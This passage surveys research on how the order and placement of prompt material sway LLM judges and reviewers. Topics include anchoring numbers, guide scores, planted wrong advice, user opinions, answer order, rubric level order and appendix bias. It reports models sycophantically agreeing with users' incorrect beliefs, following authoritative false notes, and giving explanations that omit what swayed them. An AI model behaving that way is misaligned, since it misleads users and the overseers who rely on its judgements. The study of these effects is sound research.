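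The arguments for the two orders lead to different predictions. If an early role changes how the model represents the paper, discrimination should improve more with the role first. If the effect depends on the role being close to the answer, strictness should increase more with the role last, especially for long papers. The experiment should therefore include short and long papers, and run the same model with and without reasoning. It should also check that the critical role has an effect in at least one position. Otherwise, finding no difference between the orders would be as uninformative as it was for o1.

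### How many papers it would take

A difference between two differences is hard to measure precisely, because it combines the errors of four rates. Suppose that each condition uses its own 300 flawed papers and that the judge flags about half of them. The variance of each rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / 300, and the four variances add up:

standard error = √(4 × 0.25 / 300) = 5.8 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 11 points either way. In the invented results, the critical role raised the flagged share of flawed papers by 20 points when it came first and by 10 points when it came last. Even that 10-point difference would fall within the margin. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,540 flawed papers in each condition.

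Smaller experiments are unlikely to detect any but very large effects. In *Does System Prompt Placement Matter for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Martyr moved judges' roles and instructions between the system and user messages, with about 100 examples per arrangement, and found no reliable differences. Martyr estimates that a test of that size can't reliably detect effects below about 15 points. Testing a role's position needs even more data because it compares two such effects.

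A better design uses the same 300 papers in all four conditions. Some flaws are obvious and others are subtle, and that variation cancels out when the experimenter compares verdicts on the same paper. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts on one paper in different conditions, and assume that it is the same for every pair of conditions. With n papers and rates near 50%, the margin becomes

1.96 × √((1 − ρ) / n)

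With 300 papers, this is 7.2 points if ρ is 0.6 and 5.1 points if ρ is 0.8. Pairing also reduces the number of flawed papers needed from 1,200 to 300, which matters because someone has to write and check each flaw.

Repeated runs also help, but they don't replace additional papers, because they average out the randomness between calls but not any variation in the role's effect from paper to paper. Suppose that ρ is 0.6 and three quarters of the remaining variance comes from randomness between calls. Five runs in every condition would reduce the margin from 7.2 to 4.5 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 3.6. With 300 flawed and 300 sound papers, four conditions and five runs, the experiment would take 12,000 calls for each model and pair of roles.

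A claim that the order makes no difference needs a narrow margin of error. An estimate of zero with a margin of 11 points is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The experimenter should decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, perhaps those under 5 points either way, and accept the claim only if the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

Measuring a change in discrimination (d') again takes more data than measuring a change in strictness (c). Suppose each condition uses its own 300 flawed and 300 sound papers, with one run per paper. At the invented rates, the margin of error is about 0.22 for the result on c and 0.43 for the result on d'. The 0.32 shift in strictness would exceed its margin. But if a critical role raised d' by 0.30 when placed early and not at all when placed late, the experiment could easily miss the difference.

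## Does an opinion or score shown beforehand pull the verdict towards it?

Language models' verdicts usually move towards a number or opinion in the prompt, though by very different amounts. This material can be a score from an earlier screening, an author's cover note, another reviewer's report or the user's own view of the paper. Most studies of anchoring compare prompts with and without such material, so they show whether it changes the verdict but not whether its position in the prompt matters.

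### Irrelevant numbers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune for six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. In one prompt, a spinner stops at 10 or 65. The prompt asks whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that number, and then asks for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo didn't collect a single answer but computed the probability p_i that the model gives to each answer i from 0% to 100%, and took the expected answer:

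expected answer = Σ i × p_i

This measure can pick up shifts that are too small to change the most likely answer.

When the number shown beforehand rose from 10 to 65, the expected answer rose by a median of 7.17 points across the six models. That is 13% of the 55-point gap between the two numbers, compared with 36% in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on people. The comparison is rough because the human result comes from one question and the models' results from five others. The size of the shift also varied a lot between models. Most shifts were towards the number, but Llama 2 7B's ranged from very large to slightly negative.

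These prompts ask the model to compare its answer with the number, and that comparison might cause the shift. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) left out the comparison and put the number in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before the question. Each of the 100 questions had nine possible answers, and a control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs. The answers of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B moved down by 14% of the answer range after a low number and up by 20% after a high one. Those of Llama 3.1 8B moved down by 6% and up by 2%.

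Owusu and colleagues also looked for the connections inside the model that carry the effect. They measured how far the model favoured the correct option over the option matching the irrelevant number, and called this difference m. Adding the number lowers m. They ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each seemed to contribute to the drop. Then they kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the control prompt, gave all the others their values from the prompt with the number, and calculated how much of the drop they had undone:

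share recovered = (m with the kept connections − m with the number) / (m in the control − m with the number)

In the base version of Qwen, keeping 5% of the connections recovered 92% of the drop caused by low numbers, but in the instruction-trained Llama it recovered only 41%. Within each model, the top connections for low and high numbers overlapped by about two thirds, and the connections found with low numbers worked almost as well for high numbers. A model seems to use much the same pathway whether the number is too high or too low. Instruction training changed which connections mattered most. When Owusu and colleagues used the ranking from the instruction-trained Qwen on the base version, the share recovered fell from 92% to 29%.

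*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 older models by moving a number through the eight sentences before a question. The number influenced answers most when it came first, and less as it moved closer to the question. The paper found a similar difference in 289 people, whose answers were closer to a number that came before the background information than to one that came after it. It reports this effect in people as 0.52 standard deviations, although its averages imply about 0.8.

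Wu, Guo and Yiu also argue that causal attention makes anchoring mathematically inevitable, because every later token that attends to the number takes in some information from it. The number can change the model's internal vectors this way, but later layers could cancel the change before it reaches the answer, so anchoring is not inevitable. The argument also doesn't explain why the answer should move towards the number rather than away from it.

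### Reasoning and opening prices

If anchoring is a hasty reaction, a model that reasons first should resist it better. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested this in simulated price negotiations between a seller model and a buyer model. In one condition, they instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the buyer's result as

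utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

so that a buyer who pays its target price scores 1 and one who pays the highest acceptable price scores 0. The table shows how much utility each buyer lost because of the high opening price, with and without a warning about the seller's tactic. Each figure comes from 322 negotiations per condition.

| Buyer | Type | Loss without warning | Loss with warning |
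|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, lost about a third less than Qwen2.5 without a warning and lost nothing with one. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it received the warning. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but only QwQ's results support this without a warning. Unlike a spinner's number, an opening price is evidence of what the seller will accept, so a buyer that moves towards it may be making a reasonable inference.

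### A guide score for paper reviewers

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, studied the effect of showing a judge a score that it has good reason to use. They asked three open models to review 98 health research papers and score them from 1 to 4, the scale of the UK's national research assessment. Two to four specialists had already reviewed each paper. In the guided condition, the prompt included a score and stated that a specialised model had screened the paper and assigned it. The prompt instructed the reviewing model to treat this score as a prior, or starting estimate, and to depart from it only on substantial evidence.

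In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed every paper with each of the four possible guide scores. Its final score matched the guide in 31.89% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. Preiss and Yang take this as evidence that the model didn't simply copy the guide. A reviewer that ignored the guide and always gave a paper the same score would still match it in 25% of cases, because one of the four guides would equal that score. The guide therefore raised the match rate by only about seven percentage points, despite the instruction to rely on it. In other settings the match rate reached 48%.

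Preiss and Yang then looked at cases where the guide was the specialists' own score, rounded to a whole number. With this guide, exact agreement with the specialists rose from 49.0% to 55.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.9% to 84.4% for Llama 3.1 405B, so the guide clearly influenced even the largest model. Agreement rose because the guide was right, and a wrong guide would probably also pull the verdict towards it.

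Preiss and Yang also partly tested the effect of position. Two of their prompt arrangements differed only in whether the rules, including the guide score, came before or after the paper. For Llama 3.1 8B, the guide raised agreement with the specialists by 6.6 points when it came before the paper and by 18.0 when it came after. For Falcon3 10B, the gains were 15.9 and 15.5 points. Each gain is measured against the same arrangement without a guide and covers more than 3,200 reviews, so the difference for Llama is unlikely to be noise. But the instructions moved with the score, so some of the difference may come from Llama following late instructions more closely.

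The text of the reviews changed too. Preiss and Yang took the papers that Llama had first scored too low and compared those whose scores it corrected with those it still scored too low. The balance of sentences about strengths over sentences about weaknesses rose by 0.125 in the reviews with corrected scores and by 0.022 in the others. When Llama corrected a score that was too high, it wrote less about novelty. Preiss and Yang conclude that the guide affects the reasons as well as the score.

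That conclusion needs a comparison with repeated runs. In this setting, the guided reviews corrected 69 wrong scores but also replaced 51 correct scores with wrong ones, even though the guide was always correct. Much of the movement was therefore random variation. Llama 3.1 405B's scores moved much less at random, with 76 corrections and 16 new errors. A review that happens to end with a higher score will usually contain more praise, whatever caused the increase. Comparing all the reviews written with a guide of 4 with all those written with a guide of 1 would isolate the guide's effect on the text.

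Even when a guide corrected the score, it did little to help the models find the specialists' reasons. Across the settings, the models' reviews covered about 24% of the specialists' criticisms when the guide had lowered an overly high score, and 20% when it hadn't. But they covered more than three quarters of the specialists' positive points about papers the models had underrated.

### Wrong advice in three positions

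Ni's placement experiment, mentioned earlier, is the most careful test of where an opinion has the most influence. It tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Ni cut each question to four options and selected 300 that the model answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Without advice, the model's error rate on these questions was 0.9%.

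Ni then added a note recommending the wrong option that the model found most tempting. A bare note contained only a source and a claim, such as "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B." In other prompts, the same note went on with a false argument, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The note appeared in one of three positions:

1. At the end of the system message, before the question.
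2. At the top of the user message, also before the question.
3. In the user message after the options, just before the request for an answer.

Moving the note from position 1 to position 2 changes only the channel, and moving it from position 2 to position 3 changes only the position. The error rate in the table is almost exactly the rate at which the model followed the advice. Ni repeated the experiment with a prompt that a different writer worded independently.

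| Advice | System message | Before the question | After the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim, original wording | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Claim with false argument, original wording | 61.7% | 67.2% | 40.4% |
| Bare claim, independent wording | 13.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Claim with false argument, independent wording | 59.2% | 61.5% | 37.4% |

Bare claims did the most harm late, and arguments did the most harm early. Ni summarises this with a difference between two differences:

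(system − after options) with the argument − (system − after options) without it

The result was 31.8 points with the original wording and 24.1 with the independent wording. The evidence is much stronger for arguments than for bare claims. With both wordings, an argument placed early raised the error rate by over 20 points more than one placed later. For bare claims, the gap between the system message and the later position shrank from about 11 points to two with the independent wording.

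The larger gap also came mostly from notes in which the organiser confidently stated the answer. With these notes, the error rate rose from 19.9% when the note was in the system message to 49.9% when it came after the options. When the note instead had another participant suggest the answer with some doubt, the error rate rose only from 5.0% to 6.6%. A claim placed late and given without reasons is therefore most harmful when it sounds like an instruction from someone in charge.

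Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user message raised errors by 3.4 points for bare claims and 5.6 points for arguments. Which message contained the note therefore mattered less than the note's position.

Ni didn't test why arguments and bare claims behave differently, but causal attention may explain it. An argument can change how the model represents the question and options only if it comes before them. A bare "The answer is B" conveys little before option B has appeared, but it identifies a specific answer when it comes after the options.

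The sizes of these effects may not apply to other models. Ni tested one model on one benchmark and turned off the model's long reasoning, leaving only a two-to-four-sentence explanation before each answer. Ni also cites a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The position of advice can't have much effect on a model that almost never follows it.

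### Author claims, cover notes and earlier reviews

A cover note that only announces a major breakthrough resembles Ni's bare claim, while an earlier review with detailed criticisms resembles a claim with an argument. If the pattern carries over, a misleading review would do the most harm before the paper, and a bare score or recommendation would do the most harm just before the verdict. The guide-score study partly supports this. Llama 3.1 8B moved more towards a bare score when the score came after the paper, but Falcon3 10B moved equally in both positions.

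Ni's result could also change when the task is judging a paper. A paper is much longer than one of Ni's questions, which could weaken an argument placed before it, and its quality is rarely as clear to a model as the answers to Ni's 300 questions. When Ni ran the independent wording on 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, a bare claim raised errors from 14.8% to between 43% and 50%, depending on its position. Arguments again caused more errors when placed early (73%) than late (64%), but too many answers were unfinished to be sure of the difference. Judges may therefore be easier to sway on borderline papers than on clear ones, but the effect of position is less certain.

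A judge shouldn't always resist an earlier review. As *BASIL* (2025) points out, a prompt that contains an opinion may also contain valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that a paper is sound, and then learns that a reviewer who is right 80% of the time has called it flawed. If the review is independent of the judge's own evidence, the odds that the paper is sound become

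(70 / 30) × (20 / 80) = 0.58

which is a probability of about 37%. The judge would be right to change its verdict. But the calculation gives the same answer whether the review comes before or after the paper. If the verdict depends on where the review appears, the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference. A test in both orders can therefore reveal a problem even when nobody knows how much the judge ought to trust the review.

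The influence may not show in the judge's explanation. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers with a date or a type of author, and the judges favoured answers with labels such as "new" or "expert", but their explanations never mentioned the labels. An editor who wants to know whether a cover note affected a review would learn more from running the judge again without the note than from reading the explanation.

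### Opinions from other models

Judges sometimes see what other models said about the same question. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges rated answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the opinions of six named peers.

The prompt showed the peers' opinions before the answer being rated. The peers all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. The rated answer stayed the same, so any consistent change in its rating came from the peers' opinions.

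The researchers fitted a statistical model with a term γ for each judge. A positive γ means the judge gave higher ratings when the peers were right and lower ones when they were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, γ was +0.637 for Mistral 7B. In this kind of model, that means correct peers multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by e^0.637, or about 1.9, and wrong peers divided them by the same factor. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini all had a negative γ, and Qwen2.5 7B's was close to zero.

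These signs don't show which judges followed the peers. If all six peers make the same false claim, a judge that follows them will rate an answer higher for repeating the claim and lower for rejecting it. The statistical model doesn't include whether the answer agrees with the peers, so these two reactions can cancel out. Guerra and colleagues have good evidence that peer opinions change ratings, and that the change differs between judges, but not that the judges conform. They also kept the opinions in one position, so the experiment doesn't measure an order effect.

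Extra material in the prompt can also help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Without the correct answer, four of the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With the correct answer in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which doubled the gap. Hiding everything except the work would therefore remove useful evidence along with misleading opinions. But sharing opinions among several AI reviewers can also make their mistakes more alike.

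### The user's own view

A model is *sycophantic* if it agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, even when the user gave no reason for it. This rate differed by less than five points between users who claimed to be beginners and those who claimed to be experts. In Ni's experiment, naming a professor or the organiser as the source, rather than another participant, raised errors by about 10 points for bare claims and 25 for arguments. The two results needn't conflict, because a user who claims expertise is different from a third party with authority.

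Models that score answers during the training of other models are also affected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five such models with prompts that gave a question followed by the user's suggested answer. The models stopped preferring the correct answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The suggestion always came after the question, so the results don't show whether the pull would be weaker if it came earlier.

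Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested how 106 models, many of them from 2026, respond to different ways of expressing a view. Despite the title, the questions were about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about both options in each, so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The table shows how often the models agreed that the user's option was better.

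| Wording | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | about 72% |

Stating the decision before the question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Ending with "right?" lowered agreement, especially in newer models, but ending with "maybe?" raised it. The wording therefore matters a great deal here, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of position, so it doesn't establish that models follow an early opinion and resist a late one. Parikh suggests that newer models may have learned to resist a particular form of question rather than the user's opinion itself.

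Sycophancy also grows over a conversation. Across 13 models in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of verdicts on the user's side rose from 22% to 71% over successive turns of direct questioning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found more sycophancy when the user gave an opinion over several rounds than in one. By the later turns, the user's view is more recent, the user has repeated it, and the model has already replied to it, so these results can't show which of these changes matters most.

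Ni describes a study by Ping and colleagues in which invented sources supporting the user's view made models more sycophantic on medical questions when the sources came with the question, but less so when they came after the model had answered. Someone who wants a second opinion on a paper is safer asking for the model's verdict before mentioning their own.

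## Does the order of answers, criteria or papers change the verdict?

The order of two answers can affect which one a judge prefers, especially when they are close in quality. On standard tests, the strongest current models seldom change their verdict when the order is swapped, but they still change it on harder judgements about research. A judge's scores can also depend on the order of the levels and criteria in its rubric.

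### Two answers in both orders

Researchers noticed position bias in 2023, as soon as they began to use language models as judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed individual verdicts and sometimes the ranking of the models that wrote them. *Reliability without Validity* puts the flip rates in the earlier studies at 25% to 50%.

Later results vary widely. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same title) tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on nearly 1,000 items and found position bias of at most 0.04. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. With these judges, adding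 headings and bullet points would help an answer more than putting it in the favored position.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often 15 language models, some released in 2026, changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. The models judged 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and finding it takes knowledge, logic, mathematics or programming. They gave a verdict with probabilities and no explanation. The last two columns count the JudgeBench pairs on which a model chose the answer in the same position in both orders.

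| Judge | Verdict changed, RewardBench | Verdict changed, JudgeBench | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 14 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 8 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 24.6% | 9 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 83 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 34.7% | 27 | 94 |

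GPT-6 Astra was almost unaffected by order. GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs when the two answers were swapped. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because none of its verdicts changed when Li and colleagues sent 48 requests two more times each. The favoured position also depended on the task. Qwen3 32B favoured the second answer on JudgeBench, but on RewardBench it chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 80 pairs, and whichever came second on 44.

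### Judging research designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to peer review. Each of their 1,858 pairs contained an experiment design reconstructed from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added. The designs were about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder design each time.

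Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders on only 43% of pairs. A pair that it gets right in one order counts as half correct in the first figure and as wrong in the second. The share of pairs where the order decided the answer, or noise did, is therefore

2 × (66% − 43%) = 46%

The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, judged 86% to 88% of single comparisons correctly, and 78% to 79% of pairs correctly in both orders. By the same calculation, their answers changed with the order on 14% to 20% of pairs. This rate of changed answers is higher than it would be on a random set of designs, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models already solved in both orders.

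When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. A model could produce this pattern by simply favouring whichever design came first, so Ebadian and colleagues had another model check the explanations. In 92% of the cases where Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the added flaw. It could therefore recognise the flaw, but when the flawed design came first, it excused the flaw or gave it too little weight. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag in one order and praised it in the other. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts the model's view of the sound one, but they have no clear explanation.

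*Reliability without Validity* reports a position bias of only 0.004 for the same model, Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions. So a judge that passes a standard test for position bias can still show that bias when judging research designs.

Several other recent studies found that verdicts often changed on tasks where quality is a matter of opinion. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 11 judges compare research ideas. Ten of them gave the same overall verdict after a swap on 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, and GPT-4o did so on 45.0%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), judges compared chatbot responses containing advertising, and swapping the responses changed an average of 27% to 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 30% to 32% of Claude Opus 4.6's. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs across four tests. The last two studies also let judges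 call a tie and counted a change from a tie to a win as a changed verdict, so their rates aren't comparable with those on JudgeBench.

### Why close pairs flip most

A small model of the judge explains the link with closeness. Suppose a judge estimates the difference in quality between answers X and Y as d, which is positive if X is better, and adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. It then prefers X in the first slot if

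d + b > 0

and in the second slot if

d − b > 0

The verdict changes only when d lies between −b and b, so a fixed bonus determines the verdict only for close pairs.

Real judgements also contain noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bonus b is 0.3, two equally good answers each win 62% of the time in the first slot and 38% in the second, a gap of 24 points. With the same bonus, an answer that is better by 2 wins 99% of the time in the first slot and 96% in the second.

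*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared easy and hard pairs of answers. The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability answering the same question, and the hard pairs came from a single model answering it six times. The share of inconsistent verdicts was higher on the hard pairs for all 13 judges, rising from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. These figures include random noise, which also matters more on close pairs. Human verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, but a different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

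The effect of order depends on how close the answers seem to the judge. On JudgeBench, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so a judge that can work out the solution sees a large difference. If it can't, the two may look equally plausible, and their position can decide the verdict. This would explain why GPT-6 Astra was as steady on JudgeBench as on RewardBench, while GPT-4.1 mini was much less steady on JudgeBench. *Reliability without Validity* found that models also diverged between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. From the first to the second, Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40%.

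The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also fit this account. On JudgeBench pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, they were right 60% to 69% of the time. Where the verdict changed, their original verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would give.

A judge sometimes states high confidence in a verdict that depends on order. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 gave at least 90% confidence on 80 of the 208 pairs where its verdict changed, while GPT-6 Astra did so on none of its 23.

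The advantage of a position can also depend on what the answers contain. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical plain answers, and they called a tie every time in both orders. When only one answer displayed citations, some judges' preference for it depended on its position. A test with only identical answers would have missed this. Allowing ties in that test may also have hidden a small preference for one position, which a forced choice would have shown.

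### What a slot preference does to a ranking

Suppose a judge compares answers from models X and Y to 100 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. On 70 questions it picks the same answer both times, 35 from X and 35 from Y. On 24 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on the other six it picks whichever comes second.

An experimenter who always shows X first counts 35 + 24 = 59 wins for X, while one who always shows X second counts 35 + 6 = 41. The judge rates the two models equally in its consistent verdicts, but either could appear to win by 18 questions.

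The size of this shift depends on the difference between the two kinds of changed verdict, 24 − 6. If there were 15 of each, X would win 50 in either position. The overall result would then be fair to the two models, but the verdict on a single paper could still depend on the order.

On JudgeBench, the effect of order depended on the judge. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, a model's share of wins would be 19 percentage points higher if its answers were always shown first than if they were always shown second. With Gemini 3 Flash, it would be 19 points lower. With Claude Sonnet 5, the difference would be less than one point, although the order changed 8.7% of that judge's verdicts.

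Order is also less likely to change a ranking when the answers differ greatly in quality. In *AgentLens* (2026), a judge compared the work of two programming agents, one running Claude Opus and the other a weakened Claude Haiku. Swapping their order did not reverse the result on any of the five average measures. This is little evidence of how order affects a comparison between models of similar strength, which is when people most need a judge.

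### Score levels and criteria in a rubric

A judge can avoid the order of answers by scoring each one alone, but when Ebadian and colleagues had models score the designs separately, every model was worse at telling sound designs from flawed ones, by 4 to 19 points. The criteria in the rubric also still come in some order.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a score from a list of described levels is a multiple-choice question. They tested six open models on chat answers, stories and summaries. For a rubric with five levels, they used ten orders (five rotations of the list and the reverse of each), so that every score appeared in every position twice. A judge with no preference for a position would choose each position 20% of the time, however lenient or strict it was.

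When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last level in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last level 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often.

This preference can affect how strict a judge is. Rubrics often run from 1, the worst score, to 5, the best. In that order, Gemma's preference for the last level should make it more lenient, and GPT-OSS-20B's preference for the first should make it stricter. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 should reverse both effects. An operator could therefore make a judge harsher by reordering the levels without rewording them, and an experimenter comparing two critical prompts has to keep the levels in the same order.

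For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five levels and larger with two or nine. More reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B scored stories, the measured bias fell by more than two thirds from low to medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

The order of the criteria also affected the scores. Xu and colleagues asked language models to judge stories on six criteria, such as coherence and surprise, and summaries on four, and moved each criterion through every position. A criterion's position made a statistically significant difference to its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. On a five-point scale, the average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the task. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5 9B on summaries.

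At a conference, a gap of that size could be the difference between a paper passing and failing on soundness. But these judges gave scores without reasons, and the Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off. The study included none of the leading commercial models, so current reviewing systems may be less sensitive to order.

Changing the order of the levels changed the ranking of answers, so it did not shift every score by the same amount. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question by their scores, once with the levels in the usual order and once with the scores averaged over the ten orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the test. For GPT-OSS-120B, it differed on 21% to 38% of questions, even though that judge had almost no overall preference for a position.

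These percentages probably overstate the effect of order. With one fixed order and no randomness, a judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so several of the four answers may share the top score. Averaging over ten orders produces fractions that break such ties, so some of the changes may come from finer scores rather than position bias. Either way, a system that trains a model on its highest-scoring answer would often train on a different answer if it averaged the scores.

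### Many items in one prompt

An operator can save money by putting many papers, reviews or answers into one prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested whether models can then take every item into account. Each prompt contained 2,000 short items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, such as positive and negative film reviews. The model had to say which label was more common.

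Chen and colleagues kept only easy items, those that two models had labelled correctly one at a time. A model that labelled each item with 90% accuracy and counted the results would get the majority wrong about once in a billion attempts.

Chen and colleagues then arranged the same items in seven orders. Accuracy was highest for most of the 15 models when the majority items came first, and lowest for more than half when those items were in the middle. The gap between a model's best and worst order was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 40 percentage points, and was about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each figure comes from only about 30 prompts per order, so chance alone could produce a gap of perhaps 20 points between the best and worst of seven orders, but not 90. Two further models ran out of space for an answer so often that their results mean little.

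The models seem to have based their answers on a sample of the list. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning of the list and usually stopped within the first 200. If the minority came first, the model counted mostly minority items. Instructions to consider every item, or to count in groups, didn't consistently help the three models that received them. The order still mattered with only 100 items.

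In the experiment, the model had to give one answer about the whole collection, so the result applies most directly to an editor who wants to know whether most of a large set of reviews are favourable. A model that must write a score for every paper can't skip one as easily. It may still compare later papers with earlier ones or score more leniently further down the list, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

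### The appendix at the end of the paper

The sections within a paper also have an order, and recent models base many of their criticisms on those near the end. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) collected 800 papers from four conferences, all with appendices of at least 15 pages. They had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5) each review every paper in the style of its conference. Each model then named the section or sections behind every weakness in its review.

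About half or more of the weaknesses involved the appendix. On submissions to ICLR 2027, the four models averaged 62.0%. In human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2024, when reviewers probably had little help from language models, the figure was 8.4%. The human figure rose to 27.6% for ICLR 2027, perhaps because many reviewers now use these models.

The 62% includes every weakness with any evidence from the appendix. Only 14.2% of the weaknesses the models reported were based on the appendix alone, so more than three quarters of the appendix-related ones also used the main text. Many of these were mismatches between the two, such as an equation in the main text that didn't fit a setting given in the appendix.

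Recency could explain this, since the appendix comes last and is closest to the point where the model starts its review, but so could the appendix's length and content. If a paper has ten pages of main text and 15 of appendix, a reviewer who found fault equally often on every page would take 60% of the criticisms from the appendix. Appendices are also less polished and full of settings, extra tables and special cases, which makes errors easier to find. The human reviewers may have stopped reading before the end, or decided that a flaw on page 25 wasn't worth mentioning.

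Some of the results fit recency poorly. The models' criticisms peaked well into the appendix rather than rising all the way to the last page. Less than 30% of the criticisms from GPT-5, an earlier model, concerned the appendix, although the appendix came last for that model too. Ghosh and colleagues also gave 100 papers to GPT-6 Astra in four ways, one of which was through Codex, a programming agent that reads a file in pieces and can choose which pieces to open. In all four, more than 50% of the criticisms concerned the appendix, even though the model didn't always receive the paper as one continuous text.

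None of this rules out a recency effect, because every paper had its appendix at the end. A direct test would use two versions of the same paper, one in the normal order and one with the appendix moved before the introduction, still under its own heading. Only cross-references such as "see below" would need to change. The experimenter would give a model each version as plain text in a single request, collect several reviews of each, and count how many criticisms concern the appendix material.

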